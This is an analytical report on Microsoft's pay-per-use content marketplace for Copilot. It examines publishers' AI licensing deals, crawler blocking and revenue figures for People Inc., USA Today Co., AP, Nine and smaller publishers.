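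Vogel has not carried out the threat. Tobitt (2026) reports in *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'* that Vogel told investors in August that the balance still "definitely tips in the favour of maintaining the status quo" because Google sends so many readers. Vogel would like to keep the content out of Google's AI products while staying in its search results, but US publishers can't yet do that. Britain's competition regulator has told Google to separate its search and AI crawlers. Google is testing this, but the change hasn't reached US publishers.

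An AI company that sends People Inc. few readers has no such leverage over it, because the publisher would lose very few visits by blocking that company's crawler. The threat to block is therefore weakest against Google, the company that has reduced People Inc.'s readership the most. It is more useful against companies such as Microsoft and Meta, as long as People Inc. can block their AI crawlers without losing search traffic.

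Microsoft's ambitions may also have helped. An analyst named Weiser told Digiday that Microsoft saw a chance to become the dominant software company again and was "sparing no effort", and that publishers recognised this might give them some leverage.

### Blocking crawlers to get a contract

People Inc. began blocking AI crawlers in the summer of 2025. It does so through Cloudflare, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft deal signals pay-per-use path for AI access to People Inc. content*. A website can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but a crawler can ignore the request. Cloudflare can refuse to deliver the page because the site's traffic passes through it.

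Blocking AI crawlers gives a publisher leverage by removing the free alternative. As long as an AI company can copy an article for free, a licence mainly gives it legal safety. Once the site blocks its crawler, the company has to do without the article, find the same information elsewhere, get round the block or pay. The publisher gains most when its material is hard to replace, such as the results of People Inc.'s tests of 16,000 products a year.

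Roberts said in May 2026 that People Inc. allowed 38 crawlers and blocked between 30,000 and 35,000 different ones each day, which added up to millions of unauthorised attempts. The blocked traffic roughly indicates how much copying the company is trying to stop, but very few of those crawlers can belong to companies that would ever sign a licence. The permitted crawlers are not all AI customers either. Roberts advised other publishers to readmit the crawlers a site needs, such as those that index it for search or support its advertising.

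Vogel told investors that blocking was "very effective" and "brought almost everyone to the table". The Microsoft deal did follow within months, and the Meta deal soon after. But Microsoft was already holding hundreds of meetings with publishers that year, and People Inc. had its OpenAI agreement before it started blocking. The company may well have got a place in Microsoft's pilot anyway, because it owns some of the best-known magazines in the United States. Blocking probably made the talks more urgent, but Vogel had an incentive to credit the company's strategy when speaking to shareholders.

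A contract can also let People Inc. control how content leaves its site. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *People Inc. builds custom APIs for AI agents*, describes three stages. At first the company let some partners crawl its pages. It then switched to delivering files through Amazon's cloud storage, which made it easier to send corrections and withdraw articles. Now it is developing custom APIs, which are direct connections between one company's software and another's. They supply an article's text, author and publication date without the menus and code that a web browser needs.

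Roberts said that 90 per cent of an ordinary web page is "junk" to an AI agent, and that processing it costs the AI company money. If that is right, a licensed feed has advantages even for a company that can scrape the site, because the feed is cheaper to process and the publisher keeps it up to date. People Inc. hasn't said who will use the new connections or what they will cost.

### Microsoft advises publishers to let crawlers in

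At AdExchanger's conference in Las Vegas in May 2026, Microsoft's Nikhil Kolar gave nearly the opposite advice, urging publishers and retailers to relax the restrictions in their robots.txt files and create material that AI systems can use directly. He said that four out of five websites block AI crawlers, which makes their content "not legible to agents", the AI programs that search and shop for people.

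Roberts, speaking at the same event, advised publishers to block all crawlers first, then find out which ones they needed and let those back in. Blocking first would also put them in a stronger position to negotiate licences.

When an audience member asked about the apparent disagreement between Roberts and Kolar, Roberts said that they agreed and that Kolar's advice was mainly for shops. A shop wants a chatbot to recommend its products because it makes money when somebody buys one, however the customer heard of it. A publisher's product is the article itself, which a chatbot can give away. Roberts made an exception for large retailers such as Walmart, which might want to block crawlers to stop competitors from building databases of their products.

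The distinction between shops and publishers is sound, but it doesn't fully reconcile the two positions, and Roberts was being generous to a business partner. AdExchanger reported that Kolar's advice was meant for publishers as well as retailers, and pointed out that it was self-serving because Microsoft needs publishers' material for its own AI products.

Roberts and Kolar are closer on what should happen in the end. Roberts doesn't want to keep Microsoft out. "We're blocking bots so that we can permission them," Roberts said, adding that this was not a "burn-it-all-down approach". Kolar runs a marketplace in which AI companies pay for access. They disagree about whether a crawler should be able to copy a page before its owner has a contract. This matters a great deal to a publisher, because an AI company that already has the article has much less reason to pay for it.

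A newspaper with a strict paywall could follow some of Kolar's advice without giving up much, by opening its free pages to crawlers and selling the rest through the marketplace. People Inc. can't divide its content so easily because advertising brought in most of its digital revenue when it joined, and it was still rolling out digital subscriptions in August 2026. Anyone can read most of what an advertising-funded site publishes, so the site has to block crawlers if it wants AI companies to pay for those pages.

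Kolar told publishers, "You have a lot more power than you think you have," but Roberts conceded that the vast majority of websites lack such power even if they block everything. If a small cooking site blocks Copilot's crawler, Copilot can use another site's lasagne recipe without the user noticing, whereas a block by People Inc. deprives it of Allrecipes and dozens of other well-known titles at once. Blocking therefore suits a publisher that already has some bargaining power, but gives a small site no obvious way to gain it.

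### What licensing earned in 2026

People Inc.'s licensing revenue rose 49 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $52.7 million, Rijo reports. That is about $17 million more than a year earlier. Total digital revenue grew by only $5.3 million, to $288.5 million, because digital advertising fell 8 per cent. If licensing had stayed flat and nothing else had changed, digital revenue would have fallen by about 4 per cent, ending an eleven-quarter run of growth.

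Besides payments from AI companies, the $52.7 million includes payments from Apple News and other services that republish the company's articles, as well as revenue from the use of the *Better Homes & Gardens* name on products at Walmart. Management has mostly credited these older businesses for the growth in licensing. When licensing grew 36 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, the first after the Microsoft announcement, Halpin attributed the growth to Apple News and similar partners, said that the Meta deal had contributed "a little bit", and didn't mention Microsoft.

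Licensing and other revenue continued to grow, rising 26 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 (IAC, 2026). The evidence that Microsoft contributed to this growth is slight. Quartr's *TD Cowen's 54th Annual Technology, Media & Telecom Conference summary* (2026) lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among the sources of growth, but Quartr's other version singles out only Meta and OpenAI.

People Inc. has not disclosed what Microsoft pays it, but the early payments can't have been large by the publisher's standards. Microsoft had put $10 million into the whole programme by February 2026, which is less than a fifth of People Inc.'s licensing revenue for the third quarter. The payments may have grown since, but neither company has said so.

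The growth in licensing has not been enough to protect jobs either. People Inc.'s print revenue fell 16 per cent in the third quarter, and its total revenue fell 5 per cent to $409.9 million. On 29 October 2026, four days before the parent company published those results, Vogel told staff that People Inc. was cutting 195 jobs, as Knapp (2026) reports in *People Inc. Cuts 195 Staffers Across Print and Legacy Web Brands*.

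## USA Today Co.: what the accounts show about licensing income

USA Today Co. publishes the kind of article that answers a parent's question about school closures. It owns *USA Today*, more than 200 local titles in the United States, and Newsquest, a British newspaper group. Like People Inc., it reports to investors every quarter, but it puts its AI income in a narrower revenue category, so its accounts are more useful for estimating what a publisher in the marketplace earns.

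USA Today Co., then called Gannett, announced its agreement with Microsoft on 30 October 2025. On a call with investors that day, chief executive Michael Reed said the company was one of a "select few" US publishers in the Copilot pilot (*TDAY Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025).

Two other AI deals began contributing in the same quarter. One, with the AI search company Perplexity, took full effect on 8 October. The other, with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, runs for several years and covers new and archived articles. In *TDAY Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Reed called the Meta deal USA Today Co.'s largest AI licensing deal to date, so Microsoft's is smaller.

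### The "digital other" line

USA Today Co. counts its AI licensing income in a revenue line called "digital other". The line also includes syndication, in which other outlets pay to republish articles, and affiliate content, which typically earns a commission when readers buy something through a link. The company doesn't disclose how much of the line comes from AI licensing.

Digital other revenue was $17.1 million in the third quarter of 2025, the last quarter before the Microsoft agreement, according to PPC Land's *Gannett reports third quarter results, announces Microsoft AI licensing deal* (2025). The figures for the next four quarters follow.

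| Quarter | Digital other | A year earlier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about $27 million | about $21 million | about $6 million (27.1%) |
| First quarter of 2026 | $33.75 million | $14.96 million | $18.8 million (125.6%) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $20.4 million | $17.0 million | $3.4 million (20.2%) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $21.3 million | $17.1 million | $4.2 million (24.8%) |

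The 2026 totals come from Digiday's *USA Today Co.’s AI licensing deals drive ‘notable’ revenue in Q1*, PPC Land's *USA TODAY Co. loses 22 million monthly unique visitors in one quarter* (2026) and Griffin's *What USA Today (TDAY) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026). The year-earlier figures are calculated from the growth percentages. The fourth-quarter 2025 total is approximate because finance chief Trisha Gosser said only that the line had grown by 27.1 per cent year on year and by about $10 million from the previous quarter.

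That $10 million exaggerates the initial effect of the AI deals. Digital other was already about $21 million in the last quarter of 2024 and fell to about $15 million in the next, before the company had signed with Microsoft or Meta. Christmas shopping might explain some of that, since affiliate income depends on readers buying things, but the company hasn't said. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes most of this seasonal effect and shows digital other growing by about $6 million. Some of the increase was income from Perplexity that the company had expected a quarter earlier.

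Over the four quarters in the table, digital other revenue was about $103 million, $32 million more than in the previous four quarters. Total revenue over the same period was about $2.2 billion, so the increase from AI deals, syndication and shopping links combined was roughly 1.5 per cent of revenue.

### Where the $18.8 million comes from

People often quote $18.8 million as the company's AI revenue for the first quarter of 2026. The company never reported such a figure. It reported that digital other had risen 125.6 per cent to $33.75 million, which means that the line was 2.256 times as large as a year earlier:

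- $33.75 million ÷ 2.256 = $14.96 million in the first quarter of 2025
- $33.75 million − $14.96 million = $18.79 million of growth

The $18.8 million is therefore the increase in the whole "digital other" line, which includes syndication and affiliate content. PPC Land (2026) correctly described it as extra revenue for the category, but its headline was "USA TODAY Co. makes more money from AI than ads in a single quarter". Digital advertising earned $80.9 million that quarter, more than twice the total for digital other.

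The company's actual AI income could be higher or lower than $18.8 million. Assuming the line contained no AI income a year earlier, the AI deals earned $18.8 million if syndication and affiliate content held steady at $14.96 million, $20.8 million if those older businesses shrank by $2 million, and $16.8 million if they grew by $2 million. Most of the increase probably came from AI, because Reed said the deals had a "notable impact" on the quarter and nobody at the company suggested that syndication or shopping links had grown sharply.

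### Why Microsoft's share can't be worked out

Microsoft's payments could not be worked out even from an exact figure for AI income. The Perplexity, Microsoft and Meta deals all started within one quarter, so Microsoft's was never the only new income in any period. Kristin Roberts, who runs the company's media business, said that some of its AI deals pay direct licensing fees and others share revenue, but she did not say which customers had which.

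Management's comments give only faint clues about Microsoft's contribution. When Gosser explained the growth in the last quarter of 2025, she credited Meta and the delayed Perplexity income and didn't mention Microsoft. But MarketBeat (2026) named Meta and Microsoft in its summary of the same call, perhaps because Reed had talked about both deals. In April 2026, Reed said Microsoft and Meta had both affected the first quarter. This might mean that Microsoft's payments had grown, or just that Reed was listing the company's best-known customers.

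Microsoft had put $10 million into the whole programme by mid-February 2026. Over the two quarters from October to March, USA Today Co.'s "digital other" revenue grew by about $25 million compared with a year earlier, so even if the company had received all $10 million, most of that growth would have come from other sources. An equal split among the seven named publishers would have given each about $1.4 million. Unless Microsoft's payments jumped in the last six weeks of that period, Microsoft was a minor contributor to the company's best quarter for licensing.

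A small payment could mean that Copilot rarely uses the company's articles or that Microsoft pays a low rate for them, and the accounts show neither the number of answers nor the price. USA Today Co. sells a lot of local news, which has few substitutes but interests few people outside the area. Reed told investors that most of the blocked AI crawlers were trying to collect local articles. This is evidence of what AI companies want to copy, but Microsoft's payments depend on what Copilot uses in its answers.

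The accounts show that joining Microsoft's pilot did not stop USA Today Co. from selling to a competitor, since it signed its larger agreement with Meta in the same quarter.

### High margins and uneven timing

Reed described the Meta and Microsoft agreements as "high-margin". In its results for the last quarter of 2025, USA TODAY Co. (2026) said it expected its AI deals to be "highly accretive" to profit. The company has already paid reporters to write the articles for its own readers, so licensing them costs little extra. There is some added expense because the company is now reformatting its articles so that machines can read them more easily, as Reed told investors in August.

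The profit figures are consistent with high margins on licensing. In the first quarter of 2026, the company's adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and certain unusual items) rose by $22.6 million from a year earlier, while digital other revenue rose by $18.8 million. In the next quarter, adjusted EBITDA fell by $16.2 million from the first quarter, and digital other revenue fell by about $13.4 million. Licensing doesn't explain all of these changes, because the company was also cutting costs and losing advertising. But the two figures would be unlikely to have moved so closely together if the licensing income had been expensive to earn.

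The margin is high, though, only because advertising and subscriptions pay for the reporting. If they no longer covered that cost, licensing would have to help pay reporters' salaries, and the same payments from Microsoft and Meta would look much less profitable.

Reed also called the income "a little bit lumpy or unpredictable" in the short run. Gosser had warned in February that its timing would vary because of how the AI agreements are structured. The company hasn't published those structures, but in a hypothetical contract, an AI company might agree to pay $12 million for an archive and $1 million a quarter for new articles. If the publisher counted the archive payment as revenue when it handed over the files, it would report $13 million in the first quarter and $1 million in the second, even though the customer's interest in its work hadn't changed.

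Something similar may explain why digital other fell by 40 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026. Gosser told investors on 30 April, only a month into the second quarter, that licensing would contribute less. A drop like this is easier to predict from a schedule of payments than from how often people will ask Copilot about the news. The fall is therefore poor evidence that Copilot had started using fewer of the company's articles.

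Pay-per-use income could be steadier than large archive sales. Digiday reported that Reed expects current reporting to become more valuable to AI companies than the archive. That would favour Microsoft's marketplace, which focuses on grounding. But Reed also sees more money in archives the company has not yet digitised, and the company's largest AI deal covers both current reporting and archives.

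### Licensing income against losses elsewhere

In a statement on the first-quarter results, quoted in MediaPost's *Driving Digital*, Reed said that digital subscriptions and digital other were the main drivers of the improvement in digital revenue. Digital subscription revenue grew by about $2.7 million, a seventh of the increase in digital other. Without the growth in digital other, the company's total digital revenue would have fallen that quarter.

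The company's other results then got worse. The percentages below compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

| Quarter | Average monthly visitors | Digital advertising revenue | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 179 million | +1.8% | −5.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 180 million | −3% | −4.0% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 158 million | −9.2% | −8.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 161 million | −13.9% | −7.4% |

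The sale of some newspapers slightly increased the fall in total revenue. On a like-for-like basis, revenue fell by 1.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, 6.1 per cent in the second and 5.8 per cent in the third.

Over the first nine months of 2026, digital other revenue grew by about $26 million, slightly more than the roughly $23 million fall in digital advertising revenue. But most of that growth came in the first quarter. In the second and third quarters together, digital other grew by less than $8 million while digital advertising fell by about $20 million.

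AI did not cause all of the lost advertising. Gosser attributed the second-quarter decline to three causes of roughly equal size: changes in search, the loss of a partner that sold advertising automatically, and a policy change at another platform that hurt one of the company's sponsored-link partners. A third of that quarter's $8.1 million decline is about $2.7 million, so the $3.4 million growth in digital other revenue was enough to cover the part connected with search, but not the whole decline. By the third quarter, the advertising losses were about 50% larger.

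Uneven income is also awkward for the company because it has $952.9 million of debt and needs cash for interest every quarter, whether or not an AI company has signed a contract. In November the company lowered its forecast for 2026 and now expects like-for-like revenue to fall by a mid-single-digit percentage instead of a low-single-digit one. Gosser said the timing of expected AI deals was part of the reason, Griffin reports. The company now expects to get more than half of its revenue from digital products in 2027, a year later than it had hoped, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026).

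USA Today Co. is cutting costs by $100 million a year, partly by cutting jobs, according to Editor & Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%* (2026). That is about three times the increase in "digital other" revenue in the year after the Microsoft agreement. Reed told investors that the company expected to announce one or two more AI licensing agreements before the end of 2026, but acknowledged that deals had slowed across the industry.

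## Other sellers: The Associated Press, Nine and small publishers

In its February announcement, Microsoft promised to support publishers of all sizes, from large international organisations to "specialized and independent voices". People Inc., USA Today Co. and The Associated Press (AP) are all at the large end of that range. Unlike the other two, AP sells its reporting mainly to other news organisations, which publish it under AP's name.

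AP joined the marketplace around the start of November 2025, days after USA Today Co. announced its own agreement. Kristin Heitmann, AP's chief revenue officer, told Digiday's *Media Briefing* that AP wants organisations "of all sizes and shapes" to pay for premium content, and is willing to join any scheme that protects intellectual property and pays fair value for it. She thought the marketplace met both conditions, but called it "very early days and experimental". AP had signed only the week before, so it did not yet know how much the contract would earn.

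Heitmann said another reason was that AP wanted "a seat at that table". She meant a chance to influence the rules, and to object to them when necessary, on behalf of AP and its customers.

AP could risk trying pay-per-use licensing with Microsoft because it already had two other AI deals. In July 2023 OpenAI licensed part of AP's text archive and gave AP access to OpenAI's technology and expertise, according to Fortune's *OpenAI strikes deal with Associated Press to license archive of news stories* (2023). In January 2025 AP agreed to send Google a feed of current news for its Gemini app, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026). AP hasn't disclosed the price of any of the three deals.

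### Who is paid for a syndicated story

The Fortune article about AP's OpenAI deal is an AP story that Fortune republished. If Copilot uses Fortune's page to answer a question about the deal, Microsoft could owe money to AP for writing the story, to Fortune for publishing it, or to no one, since Fortune isn't one of the marketplace's named publishers. Neither Microsoft nor AP has said publicly which would apply.

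Microsoft's Nikhil Kolar told Digiday that publishers remove anything they have no right to license. His example was a photograph, but the same reasoning applies to agency stories. A newspaper that buys AP's reports for its own readers probably can't resell them to an AI company, so it would have to remove them from what it licenses. AP would then be the only seller of its own work in the marketplace.

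The newspapers' copies would still be on the open web, though, where Copilot can find them. Suppose an answer about a hurricane earns 5 cents and rests entirely on one AP report. Copilot finds the report in AP's licensed feed and on the free websites of four newspapers. AP's income depends on the rule Microsoft uses:

| Rule (invented example) | AP receives |
|---|---|
| Treat all five copies as AP's work | 5 cents |
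| Divide the money equally among the five pages | 1 cent |
| Pay only for what the licensed version adds to the free web | nothing |

Microsoft could probably recognise most copies, because they carry AP's name and nearly identical wording. The last rule is a bigger threat to AP, whose stories are free on many sites, including its own. However, the feed can deliver a story as soon as AP publishes it and then send any corrections, whereas a newspaper's copy may stay wrong for years.

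AP also has to think about the newspapers that buy its stories. When a reader gets an AP report from Copilot instead of a local paper's site, Microsoft may pay AP, but the paper loses a visit. A paper that loses enough visits has less reason to keep paying AP. Heitmann's wish to speak for AP's customers is therefore partly self-interest, but AP's interests and theirs don't always match. In the hurricane example, the rule that is best for AP gives the four newspapers nothing.

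### The other American publishers

Condé Nast, Hearst Magazines, Business Insider and Vox Media have disclosed almost nothing about their part in the marketplace, and Microsoft has published little beyond their names. Their other AI deals are better known. Press Gazette lists OpenAI agreements with Condé Nast, Hearst and Vox Media, and an earlier Microsoft deal that included Hearst Magazines. In July 2025, Condé Nast and Hearst also signed multi-year contracts to supply Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant. Business Insider's German owner, Axel Springer, has agreements with both OpenAI and Microsoft. Condé Nast, Business Insider and Vox Media are also suing the AI company Cohere.

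Microsoft therefore designed the marketplace with companies that already had lawyers and some experience of AI contracts. This was a sensible start because such companies can spot problems in a draft and have enough articles to make a trial worthwhile. But this approach provides no evidence about how a publisher with five employees would fare.

### Nine's agreement in Australia

On 3 July 2026, Microsoft and Nine Entertainment announced what they called the first agreement of its kind in Australia (Microsoft, 2026). Nine owns newspapers, a television network and the streaming service Stan. The agreement covers *The Australian Financial Review*, *The Sydney Morning Herald*, *The Age* and *Brisbane Times*. AdNews also lists WAToday.

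Copilot can use the text of these papers' articles beyond the short preview that non-subscribers see, but it shows its users only headlines, snippets and summaries, with a link to the paper for the full story. The companies haven't said how long a summary can be. The length matters a great deal to Nine, whose newspapers depend on subscriptions more than People Inc.'s magazines do. If a summary includes the main finding of a paywalled investigation, some readers will no longer need to subscribe to learn it.

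*Nine, Microsoft sign Australian-first AI news content deal* (Lee, 2026) sets out both sides of this dispute. Supporters argue that such deals bring in new money as search traffic declines, and that naming the source keeps readers in touch with the original reporting. Critics reply that a summary can satisfy a reader's curiosity even when it names the source, so the publisher trades a long-term relationship with its readers for a short-term fee. The number of people who click through from Copilot to Nine's papers would help settle the matter, but neither company has published it.

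The price is also undisclosed. Nine (2026) called the agreement a "landmark" in its annual results, but in its profit guidance for the year to June 2027, Nine assumed about as much licensing revenue as in the previous year. It signed with Microsoft in July, after the previous year had ended, so the Microsoft money should have increased the total. The payment may be small, Nine may expect other licensing income to fall, or it may be cautious.

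Nine doesn't report licensing revenue separately, but its accounts allow a rough minimum estimate. Digital subscription revenue at its newspapers rose 15 per cent in the year to June 2026, while subscriptions and licensing combined rose only 11 per cent, to A$215.6 million. Nine says licensing grew too, but to hold combined growth to 11 per cent, it must have grown more slowly than subscriptions and been worth at least about A$40 million the year before. An extra one or two million dollars from Microsoft would hardly show in a total of that size, so the forecast is consistent with a modest payment but can't prove one.

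Nine's agreement with Microsoft is probably separate from the marketplace. Neither company mentioned the marketplace when announcing the agreement, and Nine described it to shareholders as a content licensing agreement with Copilot. People Inc., USA Today Co. and AP all named the marketplace when they disclosed their deals. If Nine had joined the marketplace, Microsoft would also have had good reason to advertise its first foreign seller.

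There is some doubt about whether Nine's agreement is separate from the marketplace, because both let Copilot ground its answers in paywalled articles that Microsoft pays to use. Microsoft also planned to let the marketplace deliver content under contracts made elsewhere, so Nine's articles could be delivered through it under a separate licence. But unless Microsoft or Nine says the deal is part of the marketplace, it is not evidence that the marketplace has expanded abroad.

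Microsoft's deal with Nine looks more like the kind the marketplace was supposed to replace. The Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford, reported an industry observer's view that OpenAI appeared to be signing one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Microsoft and Amazon were trying marketplaces. In Australia, Microsoft has started with only Nine, which has annual revenue of A$2.2 billion.

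Nine can also sell to AI users without Microsoft. By February 2026 it had licensed its journalism to two Australian companies for their internal AI systems, and it has since signed more. *Nine launches authenticated AI pilot for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in November Nine began testing a direct connection that lets business subscribers use its articles in their own AI tools. Nine also expects support from a new Australian law, the News Bargaining Incentive, which is meant to make technology platforms pay for news. A small publisher may benefit from the law but would struggle to build and sell its own AI service.

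The deal could lead Copilot to link to more Australian media without helping small Australian publishers. In January, *Australian journalism ‘sidelined’ in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows* (Meade, 2026) reported that Timothy Koskie, a University of Sydney researcher, had found links to Australian media in only about a fifth of Copilot's answers to news questions. Koskie warned that such tools would lead to fewer independent voices. If the share of answers with Australian links has risen since July, it would be worth checking how much of the increase went to Nine's titles.

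### The talks in Europe

In February 2026 Kolar said that Microsoft was asking European publishers whether they would take part and help design a contract that suited them. It was also talking to the IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising. No European publisher is publicly known to have joined the marketplace since.

Like Reuters and Axel Springer, the *Financial Times* already has its own arrangement with Microsoft, according to Press Gazette. European publishers can also be paid by usage elsewhere. In March 2026 Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express* in Britain, agreed to supply content for Amazon's Nova AI model and Alexa assistant in return for usage-based payments. Piers North, Reach's chief executive, told staff that this gave Reach more control and more information about how Amazon used its work than a flat fee would. Microsoft promises much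 the same benefits, so its marketplace will need to offer European publishers something more, such as additional buyers or less work.

### Why small publishers need a standard contract

Less work would matter most to small publishers, because a contract can cost them more to negotiate than it earns. Suppose Copilot uses a gardening newsletter in 5,000 answers a month, and Microsoft pays an invented rate of 1 cent per answer. The newsletter would earn $600 a year, which might not cover a lawyer's fee for reading the contract. At 10 cents per answer it would earn $6,000, which would still hardly justify three months of negotiation.

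Microsoft's planned click-to-sign contract would remove most of that cost. Kolar cited the news portal MSN, which republishes other companies' articles, as evidence that it can work. MSN has already switched to click-to-sign contracts, and Kolar said it now has 18,000 brands.

That number counts brands, and one publisher can own dozens of them. Microsoft's *MSN feedback frequently asked questions* refers only to "thousands" of publishers. Kolar also didn't say how many brands MSN had before the change, so it isn't clear how much of the growth came from the contract. Even so, Microsoft has signed up far more publishers than it could have negotiated with one by one.

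### The removals from MSN

Several independent publishers said in August 2026 that MSN had removed them without notice, Press Gazette reported (Brooker, 2026, *MSN removes publishers from platform without notice*). Christen da Costa, founder of the technology site Gadget Review, gave the most detailed account. The site had been on MSN for two years.

| Date | Gadget Review's daily page views from MSN |
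|---|---|
| August 2025 (peak) | up to 2 million |
| June 2026 | up to 50,000 |
| 24 July 2026 | 26,000 |
| 25 July 2026 | 8,000 |
| The following week | about 4,000 |
| Start of August 2026 | removed |

At the peak, MSN supplied 98 per cent of Gadget Review's traffic and what da Costa called "good money". By June 2026 the site had already lost at least 97 per cent of its peak MSN audience, so the removal took away only the last 4,000 or so daily views. Da Costa therefore didn't expect to lose much revenue, and the site had since found other sources of readers.

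Gadget Review had joined MSN through an intermediary called Simple Feed, which first told the site that MSN was changing its algorithm and later that MSN was removing the site altogether. The publisher of the sports site Bro Bible said MSN had treated it the same way, "completely ignoring" its original reporting. An unnamed publisher lost half of its site traffic when MSN removed it in some countries but not others. The publisher suspected a technical problem with its account, but MSN said only that it was reviewing its content to meet "evolving audience needs".

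A Microsoft spokesperson told Press Gazette that the company regularly reviews its publishing partners and may make changes for "business, quality and operational considerations", which covers almost any reason. MSN explains more when it rejects a single article. Microsoft's *Moderation guidelines for MSN Partners* describes checks by software and people, and partners can look up whether each article passed. The publishers who spoke to Brooker described nothing comparable for the loss of a whole account.

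Da Costa suspects that Microsoft is moving towards larger media brands, but didn't accuse it of wrongdoing: "it's their platform; they can do what they like." The cases fit that suspicion, and bigger publishers such as *Hello!* and the *Daily Star* have recently found MSN to be one of their largest sources of online revenue. But the complaints come from only a handful of the 18,000 brands, and Microsoft hasn't said how many it removed or how large they were. MSN's US traffic has also fallen by more than 40 per cent since July 2023, leaving fewer readers to share among publishers.

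### How far MSN is a guide to the marketplace

MSN's history shows that Microsoft can recruit many small publishers, and why they should read the termination clause before accepting the terms. Useful protections would include a minimum notice period, a stated reason for removal, payment for all use up to the last day and a way to appeal. Microsoft hasn't published a standard contract for the marketplace, so outsiders can't check whether it includes any of these.

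Gadget Review's figures also point to a risk in how articles are ranked. The site was still on MSN in late July, but that was worth little because hardly anybody was reading its articles there. A publisher in the marketplace could have the same problem if Copilot stopped choosing its work. It would remain a member but earn almost nothing, and without good usage reports it might not know why.

Success on MSN is a poor predictor of which small publishers would succeed in the marketplace, because the two services pay for different things. MSN shares advertising revenue with publishers, so articles that many people want to open do best there. Gadget Review built its MSN audience with lists and slideshows on subjects such as cars and kitchens. Copilot needs articles that answer a question, so the gardening newsletter might fail on MSN yet be valuable to Copilot if it had published the only reliable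 test of a particular pump.

Microsoft also has less reason to remove small publishers from the marketplace than from MSN. Space on MSN's pages is limited, so each article takes the place of another. The marketplace pays per use, so a newsletter that Copilot seldom uses costs Microsoft little beyond storing and checking its articles. There are no reports of Microsoft removing anyone from the marketplace. But ten months after promising to support independent voices, Microsoft hasn't publicly named any small publisher that has joined.

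Small American publishers have other ways to license their work without negotiating alone. Press Gazette reports that members of the News/Media Alliance, a US trade association, can opt into an agreement with ProRata, which runs an AI search engine. ProRata pays publishers half of the revenue from answers that use their articles. Publishers know this percentage before they join, but the payments may be small because ProRata's search engine has a much smaller audience than Copilot.

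## Yahoo and the search for other buyers

The marketplace's only confirmed buyer is Copilot, so Microsoft in effect sets the price of everything publishers sell there.

Suppose a publisher earns $90,000 a year from Copilot through the marketplace, and Microsoft proposes to halve the rate. The publisher would lose $45,000 by agreeing and $90,000 by leaving, so it agrees. Now suppose the $90,000 comes equally from Copilot and two other AI products. Leaving Copilot would cost the publisher $30,000. Agreeing to the cut would cost only $15,000 at first, but the other two buyers could then ask for the same rate, raising the total loss to $45,000, so the publisher has a good reason to refuse.

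New buyers would help publishers by adding sales and by giving them other prices to compare with Microsoft's. The buyers wouldn't bid against each other, because any number of AI products can use the same article. A small publisher with no other AI customer has no other price to compare. Large publishers can make some comparison with their OpenAI and Meta deals, although it's hard to convert a lump sum into a price per answer.

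### What Yahoo has bought

In February 2026 Microsoft said it was starting to bring Yahoo into the marketplace, and Nikhil Kolar said only that Yahoo "may be" a buyer. There is no public record of Yahoo buying content there, and Axios didn't mention Yahoo when it described the marketplace in April. AdExchanger reported in May that the marketplace was open to other AI companies, but that doesn't establish that any had joined, though one may have joined without announcing it.

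Yahoo has agreed to pay for publishers' content, but through an organisation other than Microsoft. On 12 November 2026 the Internet Licensing Collective, a non-profit that licenses the work of many publishers together, announced Yahoo Scout as its first commercial customer. Scout is Yahoo's AI tool for answering questions, and it would also be the obvious place to use any content Yahoo bought from Microsoft.

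The agreement doesn't rule out buying from Microsoft. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Eric Feng, who runs Yahoo's research group, calling the agreement "one way" Yahoo is working to support publishers. Scout could reasonably use both suppliers, because the collective offers a very large number of web pages, while Microsoft's marketplace concentrates on paywalled and specialist material.

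But at least three of the marketplace's seven named sellers have also joined the collective: People Inc., USA Today Co. and Vox Media. Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL's AI content* reported in November 2025 that the last two had joined, when People Inc. and Yahoo were already members. Members choose which licences to accept, so Yahoo may not have all three publishers' articles. If it does, it has little reason to pay Microsoft for the same articles.

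Yahoo is also a poor test of whether outside companies want to buy. It was among the first supporters of the collective's licensing standard, according to RSL Standard's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025), and so helped launch the organisation it now buys from. It also publishes news, sport and financial information, so it could one day receive money from that organisation. A contract with an AI company that had no publishing business would be better evidence of demand.

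### How the collective's blanket licence works

Until November 2026 the collective was called the RSL Collective, after Really Simple Licensing. The Reuters Institute describes two parts to the project. One is a free standard that lets website owners state, in a form software can read, what AI companies may do with their pages and on what terms. The other is the collective, which negotiates for its members.

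A crawler can ignore the standard, just as it can ignore a robots.txt file. John Boyden, the project's head of partnerships, told a publishers' webinar that Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver pages for many websites, had agreed to use the standard when checking crawlers (Veseling, 2026, *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news*).

The collective had a little over 50 partners in November 2025 and claimed more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms a year later. Those two figures aren't comparable, but the collective has far more members than the eight publishers last reported in Microsoft's marketplace.

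A blanket licence covers the content of many publishers for one fee, which a collective body divides among them. Boyden compares the collective's finances with those of ASCAP, an American non-profit that collects royalties for songwriters. Music venues and broadcasters don't negotiate with every songwriter, and an AI company would likewise sign one contract instead of, by Boyden's estimate, 100,000.

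Publishers can join the collective for free, keep their existing deals, sell through other marketplaces and leave after a month. The collective then offers an AI company a single licence covering the publishers that have accepted it.

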